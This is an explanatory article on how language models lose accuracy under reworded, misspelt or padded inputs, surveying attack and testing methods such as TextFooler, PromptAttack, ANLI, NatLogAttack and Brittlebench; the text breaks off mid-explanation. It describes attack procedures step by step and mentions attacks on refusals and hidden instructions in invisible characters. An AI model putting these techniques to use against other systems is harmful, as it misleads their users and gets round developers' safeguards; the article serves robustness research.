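# Adversarial robustness of language models to natural-language attacks, and its link to inference skill

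## What is a natural-language attack, and what is inference skill?

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a machine-learning model keeps giving correct answers when someone has altered its input to make it fail. Researchers knew by 2014 that deep neural networks are easy to fool with changes too slight for a person to notice (Kumar and Mishra, *Robustness in Large Language Models*, 2025). In large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to continue whatever text they receive, visible changes such as a rewording, a typing error or a stray sentence can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Progress has not removed this weakness. In *Brittlebench* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 lost about as much accuracy as freely downloadable models did when the words changed or extra context appeared.

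One plausible guess is that models fail this way because they don't properly work out what a text implies, and that a model better at this would be harder to fool. Testing the guess requires clear definitions of both the attack and the skill.

Here is one short question in five versions:

- as first written: "A train leaves at 3:10 and the trip takes 40 minutes. When does it arrive?"
- misspelt: "A trian leaves at 3:10 and the trip taks 40 minuts. When does it arive?"
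- paraphrased: "If a train sets off at 3:10 on a 40-minute trip, what time does it get in?"
- with an irrelevant sentence: "A train leaves at 3:10 and the trip takes 40 minutes. The dining car has twelve tables. When does it arrive?"
- with a misleading suggestion: "A train leaves at 3:10 and the trip takes 40 minutes. When does it arrive? I'm fairly sure it's 4:10."

The correct answer is 3:50 in every version, so none of the four changes should affect a model's answer. Two of them need care, because similar changes could reasonably affect it. Mentioning the dining car is harmless because it has no bearing on the arrival time, but adding "the train stops for ten minutes on the way" would make it unclear whether the 40 minutes include the stop. The model should ignore the user's suggestion of 4:10 because the text already determines the answer. If the question had been which carriage is the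 quietest, and the text contained nothing about noise, the user's opinion would have been evidence, and a model could sensibly have followed it.

A perturbation is any change to the text a model receives, whether or not anyone chose it to cause an error. It is answer-preserving if the correct answer stays the same. A natural-language attack is a perturbation in readable text that a person or program chose because it makes a model answer wrongly. The misspelt train question is therefore a perturbation, but it is an attack only if somebody chose the misspellings for that reason, so the same text can be an attack in one case and not in another. Kumar and Mishra list typing errors twice, once as ordinary noise in user input and once as a tool for attackers, alongside swapped synonyms and inserted distracting phrases.

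Preserving a question's answer is a weaker requirement than preserving its meaning. The version with the dining car adds a claim, which changes the meaning but not the arrival time. Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Sensitivity-Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models*, a preprint from a small independent group, define a meaning-preserving perturbation as one that leaves the likely interpretations of a text, and their probabilities, roughly unchanged. They add that this is a property of the perturbation and not of the model. The same is true of preserving the answer, so a model's failure on a reworded question is not evidence that the rewording was unfair.

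"Robustness" has no standard definition, which Kumar and Mishra list as one obstacle to comparing studies. Their definition covers factuality, safety and fairness as well as accuracy. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) uses a narrower definition that is more useful here, the ability to respond accurately and relevantly to inputs that contain natural-language perturbations. The definition has to include accuracy because a model that answers 4:10 to all five versions of the train question is consistent but wrong.

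### Random changes and chosen ones

Suppose a tester rewords each of 100 questions in ten ways that don't change the answer, then tries all the rewordings on two models. Model A gets nine of the ten right on every question. Model B gets all ten right on 90 questions and all ten wrong on the other 10. Both score 90% overall. But an attacker who can choose among the wordings can make model A fail every question, while model B fails only the 10 it would have failed anyway.

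Average robustness is how well a model copes with changes picked without regard to whether they do harm, while worst-case robustness is how well it copes with the changes that harm it most. Models A and B have the same average robustness, but in the worst case A scores 0% and B scores 90%.

Such gaps occur in practice. *Same Question, Different Words* (2025) reports that for Llama-2-13b-chat, a model Meta released in 2023, the best wording of a prompt could earn a reward (a score for the quality of the reply) twice as high as the worst wording with the same meaning. The size of the gap may differ in newer models. The paper also reports that the worst wordings differ from model to model, and that the usual statistics, such as how predictable the text is to a model, hardly help to identify them. This second finding seems more likely to hold for newer models, and it means that an attacker or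 a tester has to search for the worst wordings. A search that finds nothing may have stopped too early, so the worst case that a test reports is a lower limit on how bad the replies can get.

Whether the average or the worst case matters depends on who writes the text. Passengers asking about trains make typing errors at random, so the average is a fair guide for them. Hiremath and Hiremath choose the average for a similar reason, and because a tester can estimate it by sampling. The worst case matters when someone wants a wrong answer, because they will keep trying until they get one. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) takes a middle position. It argues that training against the worst change overcompensates for rare events, and proposes instead that a model should be right on all but a small fraction of changes. If that fraction is one in ten, model A passes on every question, and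 model B still fails on its ten.

### Why stability is not enough

A program that prints "3:50" whatever it receives would get all five train questions right, and no rewording, random or chosen, could shake it. Change "40 minutes" to "50 minutes" and the correct answer becomes 4:00, while the program still prints 3:50. What it lacks is sensitivity: changing the answer when a change in the text changes the correct answer. A robust model needs this as much as it needs stability. (The word is a trap, because Hiremath and Hiremath, like many others, use "sensitivity" for the fault of changing an answer when nothing relevant has changed. Here it always means the virtue.)

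Real systems can also keep an answer when they should change it. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) studied image classifiers hardened against small changes to the picture and found that they had become too rigid. Some provably kept their answer for all changes within a certain range, but the study found altered images within that range for which the answer should have changed. Part of the problem was that "small" was defined by a numerical distance between images that matches human perception poorly.

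That evidence concerns pictures, so applying it to language is an analogy, though a close one. In text, too, the size of an edit is a poor guide to its importance. Inserting "not" changes one word and can reverse an answer, while the paraphrase of the train question changes most of the words but leaves the answer the same. An edit that changes the right answer also counts as an attack if someone chose it because the model overlooks it.

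### Wrong answers and refused ones

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks on machine learning partly by the attacker's goal. NIST slides by Vassilev separate "integrity violations", which make a model's output incorrect, from "misuse", in which somebody gets round restrictions that the system's owner has placed on it. Integrity violations are the main subject here. Misuse includes attempts to obtain output that developers have trained a model to refuse. An integrity violation succeeds when the model gets a fact wrong, such as when a train arrives, whereas an attack on the developer's rules succeeds when the model complies, even if its reply is accurate.

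Success at resisting one kind need not carry over to the other. *Safetywashing* (2024) took a range of language models and correlated a score for their general capability with their results on six tests of adversarial robustness. Three of the tests aim at wrong answers:

- ANLI, whose items people wrote to fool the models of the day, correlated with capability at 81.5%, where 100% would be a perfect match;
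- AdvGLUE, which adds typing errors, word swaps, paraphrases and unrelated sentences to standard language questions, correlated at 65.5%;
- AdvGLUE++, a version with stronger attacks, correlated at 45.8%.

The three tests of attacks on refusals gave correlations between −28% and −43%, so more capable models were, if anything, easier to push into producing forbidden output.

These results cover models from 2024 and earlier, and they compare each kind of resistance with capability, not with the other kind. The positive correlations also overstate the link between capability and robustness a little. Scores on the unaltered questions behind AdvGLUE correlated with capability at 61.7%, nearly as strongly as scores on the altered ones, so much of the effect may come from capable models answering more questions correctly whatever the wording. The difference in sign is still hard to reconcile with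 a single general resistance to being fooled.

### Natural language inference

The skill has a standard test. In natural language inference, or NLI, a model reads two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and judges whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. The usual names for the three labels are entailment, contradiction and neutral. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), who built the first very large NLI dataset and described it in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, explained the task to their annotators with the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" and a hypothesis for each label:

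| Hypothesis | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| There are animals outdoors. | entailment | Dogs are animals and fields are outdoors. |
| Some puppies are running to catch a stick. | neutral | The dogs may be puppies and there may be a stick, but the premise leaves both open. |
| The pets are sitting on a couch. | contradiction | The dogs cannot be running and sitting at once. |

SNLI is a collection of about 570,000 sentence pairs whose premises are captions of photographs. About 2,500 online workers read the captions without seeing the photographs. For each caption, a worker wrote one sentence that was definitely true of the scene, one that might be true and one that was definitely false.

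The photographs tie both sentences to one scene, which removes most of the doubt about whether they describe the same event. The correct label can depend on this. For example, "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" if both sentences describe the same sinking, and otherwise the pair is neutral. Assuming that any two sentences describe the same event doesn't help, because then, as Bowman and colleagues point out, a judge's appointment to the Supreme Court would contradict somebody having a sandwich for lunch.

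For about a tenth of the pairs, four more people chose a label, and any label chosen by at least three of the five people became the final one. At least three agreed on 98% of these pairs, but all five agreed on only 58%. Agreement was lowest for the neutral label, where the line between "might be true" and "probably true" is unclear.

### Looser than logic

Entailment in NLI is broader than logical entailment. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, distinguish several grades of it. "Tom is tall and thin" entails "Tom is tall" by its form alone, whatever the adjectives are. "Tom is thin" entails "Tom is not overweight" only because of what the words mean. "Some students managed to pass the exam" suggests that some did not, although the sentence would still be true if everyone had passed. Linguists call this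 an implicature and distinguish it from entailment, but NLI annotators often accept it as entailment.

In NLI, a conclusion is judged by whether a reader would normally infer it, even if it doesn't strictly follow from the text. *About Norms and Causes* gives the example of a driver on Main Street who reports that the truck ahead braked suddenly. Readers infer that the two vehicles were moving in the same direction, close together and with nothing in between. None of this strictly follows, but a writer who knew it to be false would feel obliged to mention it. In a subtler example from *Detecting Logical Relation In Contract Clauses* (2021), airlines "saw" their costs grow. That they reported growing costs counts as a valid inference in NLI, though a company can see its costs grow without reporting it.

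Arkoudas and Batzoglou call this "entailment by democracy" and warn that a model could score well by reproducing people's systematic reasoning errors. *Not wacky vs. definitely wacky* (2023) adds that success on such tests may come partly from knowing which events tend to occur together. Both points are fair, but the loose standard is arguably the right one for everyday questions, since a user who mentions the truck expects the ordinary inferences and not the strict ones.

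NLI labels are sometimes a matter of opinion. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) examined 40 pairs from the MNLI dataset that Llama 3.1 405B, then Meta's largest model, had got wrong. All 40 left some room for interpretation, and in one case 31 of 100 human annotators agreed with the model. NLI accuracy near the top of the scale therefore partly measures agreement with a particular set of annotators.

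It also tests explicit meaning more than implied meaning. *Entailed Between the Lines* (2025) separates explicit entailments, which follow from the words and grammar, from implied ones, which take a further step of logic, world knowledge or conversational sense. It classes 9.3% of the entailments in SNLI, 3.7% in MNLI and 15.7% in ANLI as implied. Bowman and colleagues had thought that SNLI's sentences drew "fairly extensively" on common sense, but by this later count most of the entailments require less of it than that.

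### Three things called "inference"

NLI accuracy is one of three things that go by the name of inference, and claims about robustness slide easily between them.

General reasoning ability is much broader than natural language inference (NLI). In *Natural Language Reasoning, A Survey*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) treat an inference as a single step from premises to a conclusion, and reasoning as one or more such steps. They note that researchers sometimes classify NLI as understanding and sometimes as reasoning. The reasoning tests in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), few of which resemble judging a pair of captions, cover applying abstract rules, tracking objects through a story, mathematics, programming and law-school admission puzzles.

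Being good at single steps doesn't guarantee good reasoning either. Arkoudas and Batzoglou had 24 models write and check formal proofs, and found that models often made errors that the same models rejected when given the faulty step on its own. A model can evidently have the skill that NLI measures but fail to use it during a longer task.

Finally, engineers use "inference" for the computation a trained model performs when it runs, as opposed to the computation used to train it. "Inference compute" is the amount of this computation, and a model can use more of it by producing intermediate text before it answers. So "more inference makes models more robust" could mean that models are more robust when they are better at judging what follows from a text, or that they are more robust when they run for longer. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the other.

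"Inference skill" here means the ability to tell what follows from a text, measured by NLI accuracy unless another measure is named. Few NLI scores are available, however. Madaan and colleagues found that among the major language-model releases up to 2024, only GPT-3's had reported one, and it covered only part of ANLI. NLI tests could still distinguish between models, and none of the six models they tested exceeded 70% on the hardest part of ANLI. But developers had mostly stopped running these tests, so studies of newer models often use a mathematics or general reasoning score instead.

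## How are robustness tests built?

A robustness test needs altered questions whose correct answers the tester knows. A program can easily produce thousands of variants of a question, but knowing their answers is harder because an edit can change the correct answer.

Testers mainly create variants by searching for them with a program, writing them by hand, generating them from rules of logic, or applying a fixed list of edits. These methods differ in how difficult the tests are for a model and how reliably they preserve the correct answer.

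### Automatic search

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) described TextFooler in *Is BERT Really Robust?* It is a search program that later researchers often copied or used as a benchmark. TextFooler has no access to the model's inner workings. It submits texts and uses only the label the model returns and the model's confidence in that label.

One of its targets was BERT, a Google language model from 2018 that Jin and colleagues had trained to label pairs from SNLI, the dataset of photograph captions. One pair had the premise "A child with wet hair is holding a butterfly decorated beach ball" and the hypothesis "The child is at the beach." The correct label is neutral, because the child could be standing beside a swimming pool. TextFooler attacks the hypothesis in four steps:

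1. It deletes each word in turn ("The is at the beach", "The child is at the") and ranks the words by how much each deletion lowers BERT's confidence in its label. It then drops very common words such as "the" from the ranking, because replacing them tends to ruin the grammar.
2. It takes the highest-ranked word, say "beach", and looks up as many as 50 words with similar meanings, keeping only those that are the same part of speech.
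3. It tries each candidate in the sentence and uses a separate program to score how close the new sentence is in meaning to the old one. It throws out candidates that score below a set threshold.
4. It submits the remaining versions to BERT. If any of them changes the label, it keeps the one closest in meaning to the original and stops. If none does, it keeps the swap that lowered BERT's confidence most and returns to step 2 with the next word.

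The search ended with "The youngster is at the shore", which BERT labeled differently. The program stops at the first success, so swapping the first noun alone can't have changed the label.

On 1,000 SNLI pairs, TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy from 89.4% to 4.0%, using about 60 queries per pair. Much of the drop came from the ranking in step 1. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words but picked them at random, accuracy fell only to 59.2%.

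The weak point is step 3, because replacing a word with one close in meaning can change whether one sentence follows from another. In an example from Jin and colleagues, the premise describes a kid in a red hat who is running. "A kid is running" follows from it, but if the program changes "kid" to "girl", the correct label becomes neutral. A model that answers "neutral" is then right but is scored as fooled. Other swaps pick the wrong sense of a word, as when "shows" became "testify" in a sentence about a man showing ransom money. When Jin and colleagues asked people to label 100 of the SNLI attacks, the altered sentence got the same label as the original in 85% of cases.

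A language model can also write the attacks. Xu, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *An LLM Can Fool Itself*, considered that searches like TextFooler's needed too much computation to run on large models, and built PromptAttack, which asks the target model to attack itself. The request contains the original text with its correct label, an instruction to rewrite the text so that its meaning stays the same but its label changes, and one of nine kinds of edit. Three kinds alter characters, three alter words and three alter whole sentences. In one case the text was a negative film review whose writer had enjoyed only the moment "when the credits finally roll". GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, was told to add at most two characters at the end. It added ":)" and then classified the review as positive.

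PromptAttack automatically rejects character and word edits that change more than 15% of the words, and any rewrite that scores too low on similarity to the original. When it rejects a rewrite, it keeps the original text and counts the attack as a failure. The whole process took about two seconds per item.

One drawback is that the attack's strength depends on how well the target model writes. When Xu and colleagues added five worked examples to the request, Meta's small Llama 2 7B model copied the arrows separating "before" from "after" in the examples into its own output. The filter rejected many of these garbled sentences, so the average success rate against the model fell from 50.8% to 40.1%, even though the model was no harder to fool than before.

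### People writing against a model

ANLI, one of the tests that *Safetywashing* compared with general capability, consists of examples written by people instead of a program. *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) describes how online workers received a short passage and a target label, then wrote a hypothesis that fit the label but that a model would mislabel. The worker immediately saw the probability the model gave each label. If the model chose the right label, the worker tried again until it made a mistake or the worker ran out of tries. Workers earned a bonus for each hypothesis that the model mislabeled and that passed a check by other people.

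For example, one passage defined melee weapons as weapons for hand-to-hand combat, in contrast with ranged weapons. A worker asked for a contradiction wrote "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat." The model predicted entailment. Two checkers then labelled the pair. If both had agreed with the writer, the pair would have been accepted immediately, but one chose contradiction and the other neutral. A third checker broke such ties, and here chose contradiction, so the pair was kept. Nie and colleagues discarded pairs on which the writer and the checkers still disagreed, except that the checkers could overrule the writer's label.

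They repeated the process three times, and after each round they trained stronger models on the new data:

| Round | Models under attack | Source of passages | Tries allowed | Examples that fooled the model and passed the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT-Large, trained on SNLI and MNLI | Wikipedia | 5 | 18.3% |
| 2 | Several copies of RoBERTa, a stronger relative of BERT, trained also on round 1 and on a fact-checking dataset | Wikipedia | 10 | 8.1% |
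| 3 | Several copies of RoBERTa, trained also on round 2 | Wikipedia, news, fiction, speech transcripts and how-to guides, among others | 10 | 8.6% |

In the second and third rounds, the system picked one of the RoBERTa copies at random for each attempt, so that workers couldn't exploit the quirks of a single copy.

ANLI has 162,865 training pairs, 3,200 development pairs and 3,200 test pairs. Every development and test pair fooled a model and passed verification. The training set also includes pairs that the model got right, and not all of it was verified. An expert who reviewed 500 development pairs from each round considered only 3–4% ambiguous or debatable, a low rate for items written to be tricky.

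The method makes the link between robustness and inference harder to study. ANLI's writers composed new hypotheses instead of altering old ones, so most ANLI items have no original version to compare them with. A tester can measure how many items a model gets right, but not how many it would have got right without the attack. ANLI is also an NLI test, so a high score is as much evidence of inference skill as of resistance to being fooled. Selecting items because they fooled one model also biases the test against that model and related ones.

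### Rules of logic

If a poodle barked, then a dog barked. Replacing a word with a broader one usually gives a weaker claim, which follows from the original. Negation reverses the direction, so if no dog barked, then no poodle barked. Natural logic is a system of such rules that applies to the words of ordinary sentences without translating them into symbols.

Zheng and Zhu (2023), in *NatLogAttack*, used these rules to attack NLI models. Their program starts from a pair that the target model labels correctly and edits the hypothesis. A parser works out which way the rules run at each word, and WordNet, a database of relations between words, supplies synonyms, broader terms, narrower terms and opposites. The program can also insert or delete phrases and add negations. The rules give the correct label for the new pair before anyone shows it to the model:

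| Premise | Hypothesis before | Hypothesis after | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betty lives in Berlin. | Betty lives in Germany. | Betty lives in Federal Republic of Germany. | stays entailment |
| She's wearing a nice big hat. | She's wearing a nice hat. | She's wearing a nice straw hat. | entailment becomes neutral |
| A little boy is riding a yellow bicycle across a town square. | The boy's bike is blue. | It is false that the boy's bike is blue. | contradiction becomes entailment |

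To keep an entailment, the new hypothesis must follow from the old one. Since the premise entails the old hypothesis, it then entails the new one too. To keep a contradiction, the new hypothesis must instead entail the old one. For example, if the premise rules out a blue bike, it also rules out a blue racing bike.

The program avoids some changes because its rules can't determine the resulting label. Two sentences can be neutral for many reasons, so the program never turns a neutral pair into an entailment or a contradiction.

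Edits that change the correct label test sensitivity, which most attacks don't test. Zheng and Zhu found that BERT and RoBERTa were easier to fool with these edits than with ones that preserve the label. Most kinds of label-changing attack needed between one and five queries on average, whereas label-preserving attacks on BERT needed about 43 on SNLI. Zheng and Zhu suggest that the models relied on surface features of the original pair, most of which remain when only a word or two changes.

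In practice, the rules sometimes produce wrong labels or odd sentences. In one published example, the premise is "Many aliens drank some coke", and changing "soda" to "alcohol" in the hypothesis is supposed to turn an entailment into a contradiction. But aliens who drank coke may also have drunk alcohol, so strictly the new pair is neutral. Other edits keep the logic intact but produce odd sentences, such as one about an alien who did not throw tennis balls "on her cellphone". Zheng and Zhu therefore asked at least three people to label each attack, and counted an attack as successful only if the model was wrong and most of these people chose the intended label.

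A simpler way to know labels in advance is to fill in fixed sentence templates, as the builders of the HANS test set did.

### Catalogues of fixed edits

A tester can also apply a fixed list of edits to every item, regardless of how the model responds. The list doesn't adapt to a model's weak points, so it is usually a milder test than a search. But it takes little computation and tests every model on the same edits.

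The list can target the instruction instead of the question, as in PromptBench, since renamed PromptRobust. In a test of film reviews, for instance, it would misspell the request to classify them as positive or negative and leave the reviews unchanged. Since every review in the test shares that request, one unlucky wording can lower the score on the whole dataset. *PromptRobust* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) produced 4,788 such prompts by changing characters, words, sentences and overall phrasing, and used them on 8 tasks and 13 datasets. According to Xu and colleagues, the project ran attacks on openly available models and then used the resulting prompts on others, so this fixed collection came out of a search.

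Tran (2026), in *perturber*, presents a tool from IBM Research that is a catalogue in the purer sense. It contains 68 perturbations in 11 families and applies one at a time:

| Family | An example of what it does |
|---|---|
| Control | returns the text unchanged |
| Word level | drops apostrophes, so that "don't" becomes "dont" |
| Character | leaves out some vowels, so that "hello" becomes "hll" |
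| Formatting | doubles some of the spaces between words |
| Schema | reorders the fields in a template for structured data |
| Normalisation | expands "e.g." to "for example" |
| Padding | adds blank lines before and after the text |
| Context | puts an expression of urgency in front of the question |
| Paraphrasing | translates the text into another language and back |
| Reasoning | restates the question with a double negative |
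| Adversarial | hides instructions in characters that a reader can't see |

A shared catalogue of edits was built because two studies can both report results for "typos" but use different edits. With the catalogue, they can apply exactly the same ones, except for edits such as paraphrases, which a language model writes anew each time. Some newer tests also grade their edits by severity.

Small edits from the catalogue can change a model's answers. One model correctly chose wind when asked which of four things is not a form of precipitation, but chose snow when the question read "Which off the following". Tran gives twelve such cases as illustrations, so they show that these failures occur but not how often.

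Edits taken from a fixed list can still change a text's meaning or the task. Tran had another language model, Llama 3.3 70B, judge whether 313 edited texts still meant the same as the originals. It accepted all the formatting, normalisation and padding edits but only 74% of the word-level ones. The texts came from just six originals, and the judge made mistakes. For example, it accepted a rewrite of "What is the capital of France" that began "Why did the capital of France", although "Paris" does not answer a "why" question. The catalogue also marks eight entries as unsuitable for ordinary robustness tests because they plant hidden instructions or otherwise change the task.

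### Combining methods and filtering the results

AdvGLUE, introduced in *Adversarial GLUE* (2021), combines several of these methods. Its builders ran 14 attacks against BERT and related models, using items from GLUE, a collection of standard English tasks that includes NLI and judging the tone of film reviews. Automatic checks limited how much an altered text could differ from the original, and crowd workers then judged whether the examples were still valid.

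That project is often cited for finding that about 90% of the automatically generated examples were invalid or ambiguous, either because the edit had changed the meaning or because it misled people too. The share depends on which attacks the builders chose and how strict the human judges were, so it shouldn't be assumed to hold for other tests. Still, two later results suggest that the problem is large.

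The items in AdvGLUE++, a successor to AdvGLUE, had not gone through a comparable filter. Xu and colleagues found that its attacks turned 39.2% of GPT-3.5's correct answers into wrong ones. When they removed every item with more than 15% of its words changed, the figure dropped to 6.6%. This check is rough, since a heavily edited item can still be fair, but they also show heavily edited items whose meaning had plainly changed.

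The other concerns TextFooler, which overturned more than 95% of BERT's correct answers on SNLI in Jin and colleagues' experiment. When Zheng and Zhu ran it against their own BERT and counted only the attacks that people confirmed, it succeeded 34.5% of the time. NatLogAttack did only slightly better on the same data, at 35.7%. The two TextFooler figures aren't strictly comparable, because Zheng and Zhu used a different implementation that could alter the premise as well as the hypothesis. Still, the gap is so wide that BERT's 4.0% accuracy under attack probably makes the model look much more fragile than it was.

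Human filtering is slow, and it produces a fixed set of items not chosen with newer models in mind. AdvGLUE's items fooled GPT-3.5 on 25.5% of the questions it had answered correctly, compared with 42.5% for PromptAttack, which generates new attacks against GPT-3.5 itself. Attacks designed for smaller models were also less effective against other models. When Jin and colleagues tested two older NLI models on SNLI examples that had fooled BERT, the models still got 55% and 58% of them right. A model can therefore do well on a fixed test because the attacks were designed for a different model.

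### Measuring the damage

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered items that a model answers correctly. Accuracy under attack is the share it answers correctly after someone has perturbed them. The performance drop rate compares the two:

performance drop rate = 1 − (accuracy under attack ÷ clean accuracy)

The drop rate for BERT under TextFooler on SNLI is 1 − (4.0 ÷ 89.4), or about 95.5%. Dividing by clean accuracy accounts for weaker models having fewer correct answers to lose. A model that falls from 90% to 72% and one that falls from 50% to 40% both have a drop rate of 20%, although the first loses 18 percentage points and the second only 10.

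The attack success rate looks at individual items:

attack success rate = items the model got right before the attack and wrong after it ÷ items it got right before

The drop rate and the attack success rate are equal if the attack never turns a wrong answer into a right one. A search that attacks only correctly answered items meets this condition, but a catalogue doesn't, because an arbitrary edit sometimes corrects a wrong answer. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, and a misspelling makes 10 of those answers wrong but corrects 8 of the 20 wrong ones. Accuracy falls from 80% to 78%, a drop rate of 2.5%, while the attack success rate is 12.5%. Tran reports that swapping commonly confused words, such as "of" and "off", left average accuracy nearly unchanged on every model tested, even though around fifty answers changed on each.

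Published success rates also differ because researchers count successes differently. Xu and colleagues count an attack as unsuccessful if it fails their automatic filter, Jin and colleagues count every wrong label after an attack as a success, and Zheng and Zhu require people to confirm the intended label. The same attack can have very different success rates under these three rules.

### How the number of tries changes the score

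Testers often give a model several variants of each question and count it as robust on that question only if it gets all of them right. The result depends heavily on the number of variants.

Suppose each variant of a question has an independent 2% chance of flipping a correct answer. The chance that the answer stays correct on all twelve variants is 0.98¹², or about 78.5%, so at least one variant flips the answer on about 21.5% of the questions the model originally got right. If the model's clean accuracy is 90% and no variant corrects a wrong answer, its average accuracy on the variants is about 88%, but its worst-of-twelve accuracy is about 71%. For the same model, the share of correct answers flipped would be 5.9% with three variants per question and 86.7% with a hundred.

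Independence is a strong assumption. If all twelve variants flipped the same items, the share would stay at 2%. If no two variants flipped the same item, it would be 24%, the highest possible value. The share for real variants is probably in between, because more than one edit is likely to flip an item on which the model has low confidence.

Trying several attacks on each item can make a model look much more fragile than any single attack would. In PromptAttack, Xu and colleagues tried nine kinds of edit against GPT-3.5, and each succeeded between 3% and 15% of the time, averaged over the tasks. When they counted the model as fooled on an item if any of the nine worked, the success rate rose to 42.5%. If the edits had succeeded independently of one another, the rate would have been roughly 60%, based on those averages.

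Worst-case scores from different tests are hard to compare because the attacks get different numbers of tries. ANLI's writers had 5 or 10 tries at a model, PromptAttack has 9, and NatLogAttack has as many as 500 for each pair. Two attacks can also differ in strength with the same number of queries, since a search like TextFooler's uses earlier results, building each new swap on the one that weakened the model most.

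## How much do current models lose when the wording changes?

*Brittlebench*, a project from Meta, tested eight models on questions altered by a fixed set of edits. Two were commercial models, Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5, and six were models that anyone can download, three from Meta's Llama family and three from Alibaba's Qwen family. Its main results come from six sets of multiple-choice questions: MMLU (school and university subjects), ARC (school science), GPQA (graduate-level science), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MathQA (mathematics) and LogiQA (logical reasoning).

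The edits fall into four groups:

- Word-level edits misspell words, delete common ones such as "of", split or merge them, or scatter extra spaces through the text.
- Padding puts five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks before and after the text.
- Added context gives the model a persona, an emotional appeal or an explanatory restatement of the question.
- Paraphrases change the vocabulary, the syntax or both. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, wrote them.

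Some of these edits are heavy. The misspelling edit, for instance, gives every word an even chance of a typo.

The edits are meant to preserve both the answer and the information a reader needs to find it. To check this, GPT-5 compared 2,400 questions altered by the four riskiest word-level edits with their originals, and found five that had lost something crucial. Splitting "greater than", for example, could destroy the comparison a question depended on. Three experts judged a smaller sample, and their judgments matched GPT-5's on 94% of it. People also rated the paraphrases, and about 98% of their ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5. If only 0.2% of the items are faulty, they can't explain losses of several points.

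The table gives the losses in percentage points for three of the models. The last model is small by current standards. The "8B" in its name means it has 8 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Word-level | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase | Average of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.64% | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 | 2.58 |
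| GPT-5 | 73.97% | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 | 5.13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.48% | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.00 | 11.45 |

Each group's figure is the loss from its most harmful edit, so it overstates the effect of a typical edit. For Opus 4.5, the most harmful word-level edit was scattering extra spaces through the text. The model lost 4.28 points from misspellings, only 0.19 from spaces around punctuation, and about 3.2 on average across all six word-level edits. GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 8B lost about 5.5 and 5.8 points on average across the same edits.

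Measuring losses in points also makes the weakest model, Llama 3.1 8B, look more robust. By the performance drop rate, the worst word-level edit reduced Llama 3.1 8B's clean accuracy by 21.7%, GPT-5's by 12.6% and Opus 4.5's by 8.3%. The losses varied a lot between benchmarks, though. Brittlebench's 95% confidence intervals for the word-level losses overlap, running from 4.2 to 10.1 points for Opus 4.5 and from 5.0 to 17.2 points for Llama 3.1 8B.

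Opus 4.5 had a much clearer advantage on padding. With quotation marks around the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B lost half its accuracy, while Opus 4.5 lost less than 2 points. Size alone doesn't explain this, because the largest Qwen model lost 5.4 points to padding, the middle one 16.5 and the smallest 7.2. *LANTERN* (2026), which tested small downloadable models on noisy text, also found no clear link between size and robustness.

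GPT-5's results need more caution. Brittlebench ran it with minimal thinking, which allows little reasoning before the answer, so the figures are weak evidence of how it performs when it reasons at length. Its losses are also oddly uniform. Every edit outside the padding group lowered its score by at least 3.5 points, even spaces around punctuation, which lowered no other model's score by more than 1.1. Paraphrases lowered GPT-5's score by about 5 points, while no other model lost more than 1.2. These losses might have less to do with how well GPT-5 reads than with the form of its replies or the way a program scored them.

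Edits lower some models' scores more than others', so they can also change how the models rank. A single edit changed the ranking of the six downloadable models in 63% of cases. However, even a single swap between adjacent models counts as a change, and two of the Llama models were less than 2 points apart before the edits.

Scores can fall much further when a model has to write a longer answer than a single letter. On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, word-level edits cut the largest Qwen model's score from 37.2% to 0.9%. The model had copied the broken words into its code, writing "numbe r" where the program needed "number", so the program failed even when its logic was sound. These failures matter to anyone who needs working code, but they are weak evidence that the model misunderstood the task.

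In Brittlebench, chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, helped Opus 4.5 only slightly against misspellings, deleted common words and extra spaces. Accuracy fell 2.79 points without chain of thought, from 92.00% to 89.21%, and 2.38 points with it, from 93.02% to 90.64%. The 0.41-point difference is statistically significant because the analysis covers almost 250,000 answers. The analysis left out questions where a program couldn't extract an answer from the reply, which may be one reason the starting accuracy is so far above the 78.64% in the table. If so, it also left out one kind of failure that chain of thought might have affected.

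GPT-5 rated Opus 4.5's written reasoning about two points lower out of 100 when the question contained edits, and higher-rated reasoning tended to accompany correct answers. Brittlebench concludes that reasoning protects a model mainly when the edit doesn't also make the reasoning worse. The data fit that explanation, but a hard question could also lead to both poor reasoning and a wrong answer without one causing the other.

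### Separating difficulty from brittleness

An average loss doesn't reveal whether a model fails on the same questions every time or on different questions depending on the wording. Brittlebench separates the two with a variance decomposition. Suppose a model answers three items, each in four versions, and scores 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

| Item | Original | Misspelt | Paraphrased | Padded | Item average |
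|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Half of the twelve answers are right, so the mean is 0.5, every answer lies 0.5 away from it, and the total variance is 0.25. It splits into two parts:

- The variance between items measures how far the item averages lie from the overall mean. Here it is (0.25 + 0 + 0.25) ÷ 3, or about 0.167. It reflects difficulty, since item 1 is always easy for this model and item 3 always hard.
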